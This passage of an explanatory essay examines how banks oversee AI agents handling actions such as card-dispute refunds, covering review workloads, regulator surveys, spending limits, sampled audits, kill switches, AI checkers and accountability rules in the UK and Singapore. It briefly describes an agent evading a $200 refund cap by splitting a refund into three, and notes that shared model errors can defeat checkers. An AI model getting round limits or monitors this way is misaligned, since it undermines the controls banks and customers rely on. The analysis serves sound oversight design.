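More detailed guidance would not guarantee better oversight. The 2011 guidance was nine months old when JPMorgan approved its error-prone risk model, and the bank's own reviewers had already noticed the weakness. Examiners need to be able to make a bank fix such a problem before it causes a loss. The 2026 documents reasonably let banks choose their methods, but the agencies could still have advised them to record overrides and test their reviewers. Examiners could then compare the results across banks without telling any bank which model to use.

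## AI agents and the limits of case-by-case review

An underwriter considers each override, so a bank can record 500 of them a year in about 25 hours, but AI agents can complete 500 actions in minutes. In late 2025, banks and insurers told the Bank of England that agents were challenging the idea of keeping a human in the loop.

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose a large bank uses agents to handle disputed card payments. For each dispute, an agent reads the customer's message, looks up the payment, decides on a refund, updates the account and writes to the customer. That is five actions, so 40,000 disputes a day produce 200,000 actions.

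If a person spends two minutes approving each action, the work takes about 6,670 hours a day, which requires about 950 reviewers on seven-hour shifts, not counting holiday cover. At 12 minutes per review, as in the earlier example of an underwriter with 40 files a day, the bank would need about 5,700. With two-minute reviews, a bank with 20 reviewers could properly check 2% of the actions. If it required them to sign off on every action, each reviewer would have two and a half seconds per action.

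Reviewing each finished dispute once would take about 190 people, and a reviewer who reads only the final letter may not notice that the agent looked up the wrong payment. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a similar concern from one member of the consortium, which brings together banks, technology companies and regulators. The member thought firms might have to monitor a system's components in real time instead of its outputs.

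Reviewing actions one at a time can miss harm that they cause together. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned in November that agents at different firms could amplify market swings by reacting to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). If agents at ten banks each sell a modest amount of the same bond after the same news, each bank's reviewer could reasonably approve the sale, but the combined sales could still make the price collapse.

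### What firms told the Bank of England

The Bank of England (2026) held three roundtables and published a summary in February. One was for challenger banks and larger banks that focus on the UK, one for global systemically important banks, and one for insurers. Officials from the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, observed the discussions. The summary does not attribute views to individual firms.

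Several participants said traditional validation would have to change as generative and agentic systems spread. Validators have focused on how a model turns inputs into outputs, but participants thought this approach was unsustainable and not fully effective for increasingly complex models. Several suggested more testing and monitoring, with guardrails on the whole system's outcomes. For the card disputes, a validator might run 5,000 old cases through the agents and compare the refunds with the correct ones, without explaining how the language model reached each answer.

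Participants disagreed about whether their own risk departments were too cautious about AI. Most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, though some wanted supervisors to share examples of good and bad practice. Some also expected changing AI providers to become harder once agents were part of a firm's core processes. That would make it harder to stop using a faulty model.

The firms have an interest in this conclusion because they would have to pay for the reviewers, and the summary gives no error rates. The volume of actions supports their conclusion, but it is not a reason to skip reviewing the few actions that could do serious harm. Firms at a roundtable run by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) wanted to monitor the performance of models and people, with set triggers for escalating problems and the option of switching to automated tests.

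### How much autonomy agents have

The latest official figures come from a survey the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 firms answered the detailed questions about agents. A firm could report more than one kind of use.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
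| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

The last row represents about two firms. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as making payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers, so the refund system above would be unusual today. The survey relies on firms' own accounts and includes insurers and investment firms as well as banks.

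Almost all of these firms (94%) had a firm-wide AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. This is a weakness for any firm that relies on human-on-the-loop oversight.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) also gives a figure of 2%, but this is the share of AI uses with fully autonomous decisions, not the share of firms. The two surveys therefore don't show that autonomy has stayed the same.

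An industry survey found a much higher share of firms using autonomous agents than the UK survey did. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58% of all firms. Much of the gap may come from definitions, since an agent that issues small refunds under fixed rules has some autonomy but would not count as broadly autonomous in the UK survey.

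JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times story summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

### Approving only irreversible actions

A bank could let agents take any action that staff can undo and require approval for the rest, such as payments to another bank. Reversibility is also a factor in choosing between monitoring and prior approval under the OCC's framework. If 2,000 of the 200,000 daily actions are irreversible, the bank would need about 10 reviewers at two minutes per review, or about 57 at 12 minutes.

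Whether staff can undo an action depends on what happens next. Suppose an agent changes the account number for a supplier that the bank pays every night. Staff could correct the number in seconds, but after the next payment runs, the bank may be unable to recover the money. The bank could add a delay so that a new account cannot receive money for 24 hours. It would still have to look for other harmful sequences, and whoever lists the irreversible actions will probably miss a few.

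A wrongly refused refund is also reversible in theory. In practice, the bank will correct it only if the customer complains or someone checks.

### Limits on money and permissions

Limits on an agent's actions work even when nobody is reviewing them. The bank's payment software could block any refund over $200 and stop each agent from refunding more than $10,000 a day. With 50 agents, the bank could then lose at most $500,000 a day in refunds, or $1.5 million if a fault goes unnoticed for three days. Permissions also work without review, because an agent that has no access to loan accounts cannot change them, whatever instructions it receives.

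An agent might get around a limit without anyone intending it to. If the software blocks a $600 refund, the agent might complete the task with three refunds of $200. A daily limit on each customer's total refunds would prevent this, but the bank has to anticipate the problem.

Spending limits also protect the bank better than they protect its customers. If the agents wrongly refuse 5,000 refunds of $40, they stay within every limit, and the bank keeps $200,000 that it owes customers.

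### Sampled audits

Five people could check a random 1,000 actions a day at two minutes each. If they find five errors, the true error rate is probably between 0.2% and 1.2%, or roughly 300 to 2,300 wrong actions a day. If they keep finding errors at that rate for a week, the range narrows to about 0.3% to 0.7%, which is precise enough to show whether the system is getting much worse.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. Suppose a fault causes 20 actions a day to send a customer's details to the wrong person. A day's sample has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The auditors would need 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and by then the fault would have affected 600 actions. If they recognise only 40% of the errors they see, they would need about 75 days for the same chance of recognising one.

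Auditors who review a random sample of an agent's actions can find serious errors sooner by also checking more of the large or unusual ones. They should keep the random sample, because it is their only way of finding errors in actions that look ordinary. An audit comes after the action, so the bank needs records good enough to trace everyone a fault has affected.

### Automatic suspension

If the agents work around the clock, they take about 139 actions a minute. A supervisor who needs 15 minutes to notice a fault and stop the system would let through about 2,100 actions, while an automatic switch that reacts within a minute would let through at most about 140. Members of the Bank of England's consortium suggested predefined circuit breakers for some higher-risk uses. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch in September (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch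 ahead of regulation*).

The trigger is hard to set. If the system checks itself every minute and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it will stop about ten times a week when nothing is wrong. Staff may then raise the threshold until the system misses real faults. A half-hour stop would hold up nearly 4,200 actions, and the five auditors could handle only 75 of them in that time.

Stopping a system can also cause harm. Consortium members gave the example of a kill switch that shuts down a system and blocks payments across the financial system. A bank could reduce this risk with separate switches, for instance one that blocks new refunds while letting approved ones go through. It would also have to practise using them, since an untested switch may fail in an emergency.

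### One AI checking another

A second AI system could check all 200,000 actions. Suppose the agents make 1,000 errors a day, and the checker catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the correct actions. It would flag 2,890 actions a day. At two minutes per action, 14 people could review them. More than two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms, so the reviewers might get used to dismissing flags.

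The checker's value also depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the agents. A forged receipt that fools one model may fool another. The table shows how many errors remain if the checkers can detect every kind of error, and how many remain if 300 of the 1,000 errors come from a misunderstanding that all the models share. Both cases assume that the 14 people handle every flag correctly.

| | No shared errors | 300 shared errors |
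|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After one checker | 100 | 370 |
| After two checkers | 10 | 307 |

A second checker adds very little if it makes the same errors as the first. The consortium's members warned that systems can fail together even when their underlying models differ. Banks may also find it hard to choose independent systems. According to 凤凰网, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of firms' cloud and computing relationships in the October survey, and only 24% of firms said they understood their outside suppliers' AI systems in depth. A bank could therefore buy an agent and a checker from two vendors without realising that both use the same model.

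The bank could measure the checker's performance by planting known errors among the agents' actions. The daily random sample would help find errors that neither system detects.

A bank could combine these methods. If people approved the 2,000 irreversible actions, audited a sample of 1,000 and reviewed the 2,890 that the checker flagged, the bank would need about 28 reviewers instead of 950. If each action took 12 minutes to review, it would need about 170.

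### Ben Green's argument

Replacing 950 reviewers with 28 may reduce safety less than it appears to. Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that even 950 would offer little protection. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or existing laws. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a prediction or decision, which includes an underwriter's review of a recommendation but not a validator's tests.

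Green argues that policies requiring human oversight assume people can oversee algorithms, although the vast majority of research suggests that they cannot do so reliably. As a result, the policies can make flawed systems seem acceptable. If a law allows a system as long as someone can overrule it, officials have less reason to ask whether they should use it. When the system harms someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the employee who approved the decision.

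If a bank's AI agents for handling refunds wrongly refused one refund in 20, managers ought to repair or withdraw them. A rule that required only an employee's signature on each decision would let the bank keep using them. The records would show that a named employee had approved every mistake, even if that person had only two and a half seconds to review each decision.

Green wants to replace this approach with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the proposed human review works. Even with a human reviewer, it could not use an algorithm that was untrustworthy, badly suited to the task or in violation of fundamental rights. The agency would then publish the justification and wait for public review and approval.

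He writes about governments but notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. The JRC's experiment, in which bank staff chose no better with an AI's advice than without it, supports him. The trade-credit suppliers are a counterexample, because they improved on a model when they had extra information about the customer.

His remedy is harder to apply to banks. A bank does not answer to voters, so its board or its supervisor would have to give the approval. A board may want the savings expected from the agents, and supervisors would need many more specialists to examine every system in advance. Publishing the full details of a fraud model would also help fraudsters.

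### Why keep a person on consequential decisions?

The best reply to Green starts from a concern he shares. He cites Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical questions and a person's particular circumstances. Institutional oversight can show that a system treats most customers correctly, but not that a general rule suits the customer whose case the bank is deciding.

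Suppose an agent recommends closing a woman's account because she receives small payments from 30 strangers, a pattern common among money mules, but she is actually collecting for a neighbour's funeral. Developers might not have foreseen this case, but a person who speaks to her could understand it and keep the account open. Even if reviewers make as many mistakes as the agent on average, she has a strong claim to be heard by someone who can change the decision before she loses access to her money.

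This reply justifies a real hearing rather than just a reviewer's signature, but only for a limited number of decisions. If 200 of the 200,000 daily actions would close an account or refuse someone credit, reviewing each for 12 minutes would take 40 hours a day. That would require about six reviewers, which the bank can afford.

Green does not want to abandon human oversight either, but he would let people use an algorithm in making decisions only if evidence showed that it improved those decisions. Someone who values individual justice might keep a human reviewer even without such evidence, because being heard matters in itself. To respect both views, a bank can require the system to pass its tests as if nobody would review its outputs, so that human review doesn't become an excuse for launching a poor system. It can then add a reviewer for the decisions that matter most to customers.

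### Accountability in the United Kingdom

Green's warning about blame shows why it is important to decide who answers for an agent. In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, 2026). In June, the FSB began a consultation on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers (Investment Week, *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions*, 2026).

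The PRA's model-risk principles for British banks, SS1/23, already cover how a bank governs, tests and limits its models, without requiring a person to approve each output. Several participants in the Bank of England's roundtables called SS1/23 pragmatic. The firms at Oliver Wyman's roundtable agreed that it had made boards more aware of model risk, but they reported large increases in staff and cost. They were still debating whether an agent's behaviour counts as a model. A bank could avoid much of this work by deciding that it does not, which gives the bank an incentive to decide that way.

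The senior managers regime makes named executives responsible for particular parts of a firm. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said the regulator would use this regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The FCA will also apply its consumer duty, which requires firms to put customers' interests first.

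An executive cannot know about all 200,000 actions but can approve the $200 refund limit, the size of the audit sample and the trigger for suspension. A regulator can later judge whether those choices were reasonable. This puts responsibility on the person who has the power to change the system, rather than on a reviewer who has two minutes per action and no such power.

Executives need to know what regulators consider reasonable, though. In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026).

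### Singapore's guidelines

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), covers agents in its October 2026 guidelines on AI. Boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks, with clear accountability and a stated level of acceptable risk (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

The November 2025 draft from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) listed human oversight of individual systems among the controls over an AI system's life cycle, alongside testing, monitoring and change management, according to Fintech News Singapore. The draft made these controls proportionate to risk, so a bank could monitor an agent that sorts emails but require human approval before another sends money.

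MAS has also worked with the industry on a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, which deals with agents more directly. According to Fintech News Singapore, it describes how a firm might authorise an agent's actions, when a person should become involved and what to record about consequential decisions. Firms may use it but are not required to, and MAS plans to ask them in 2027 what further guidance on agents they need.
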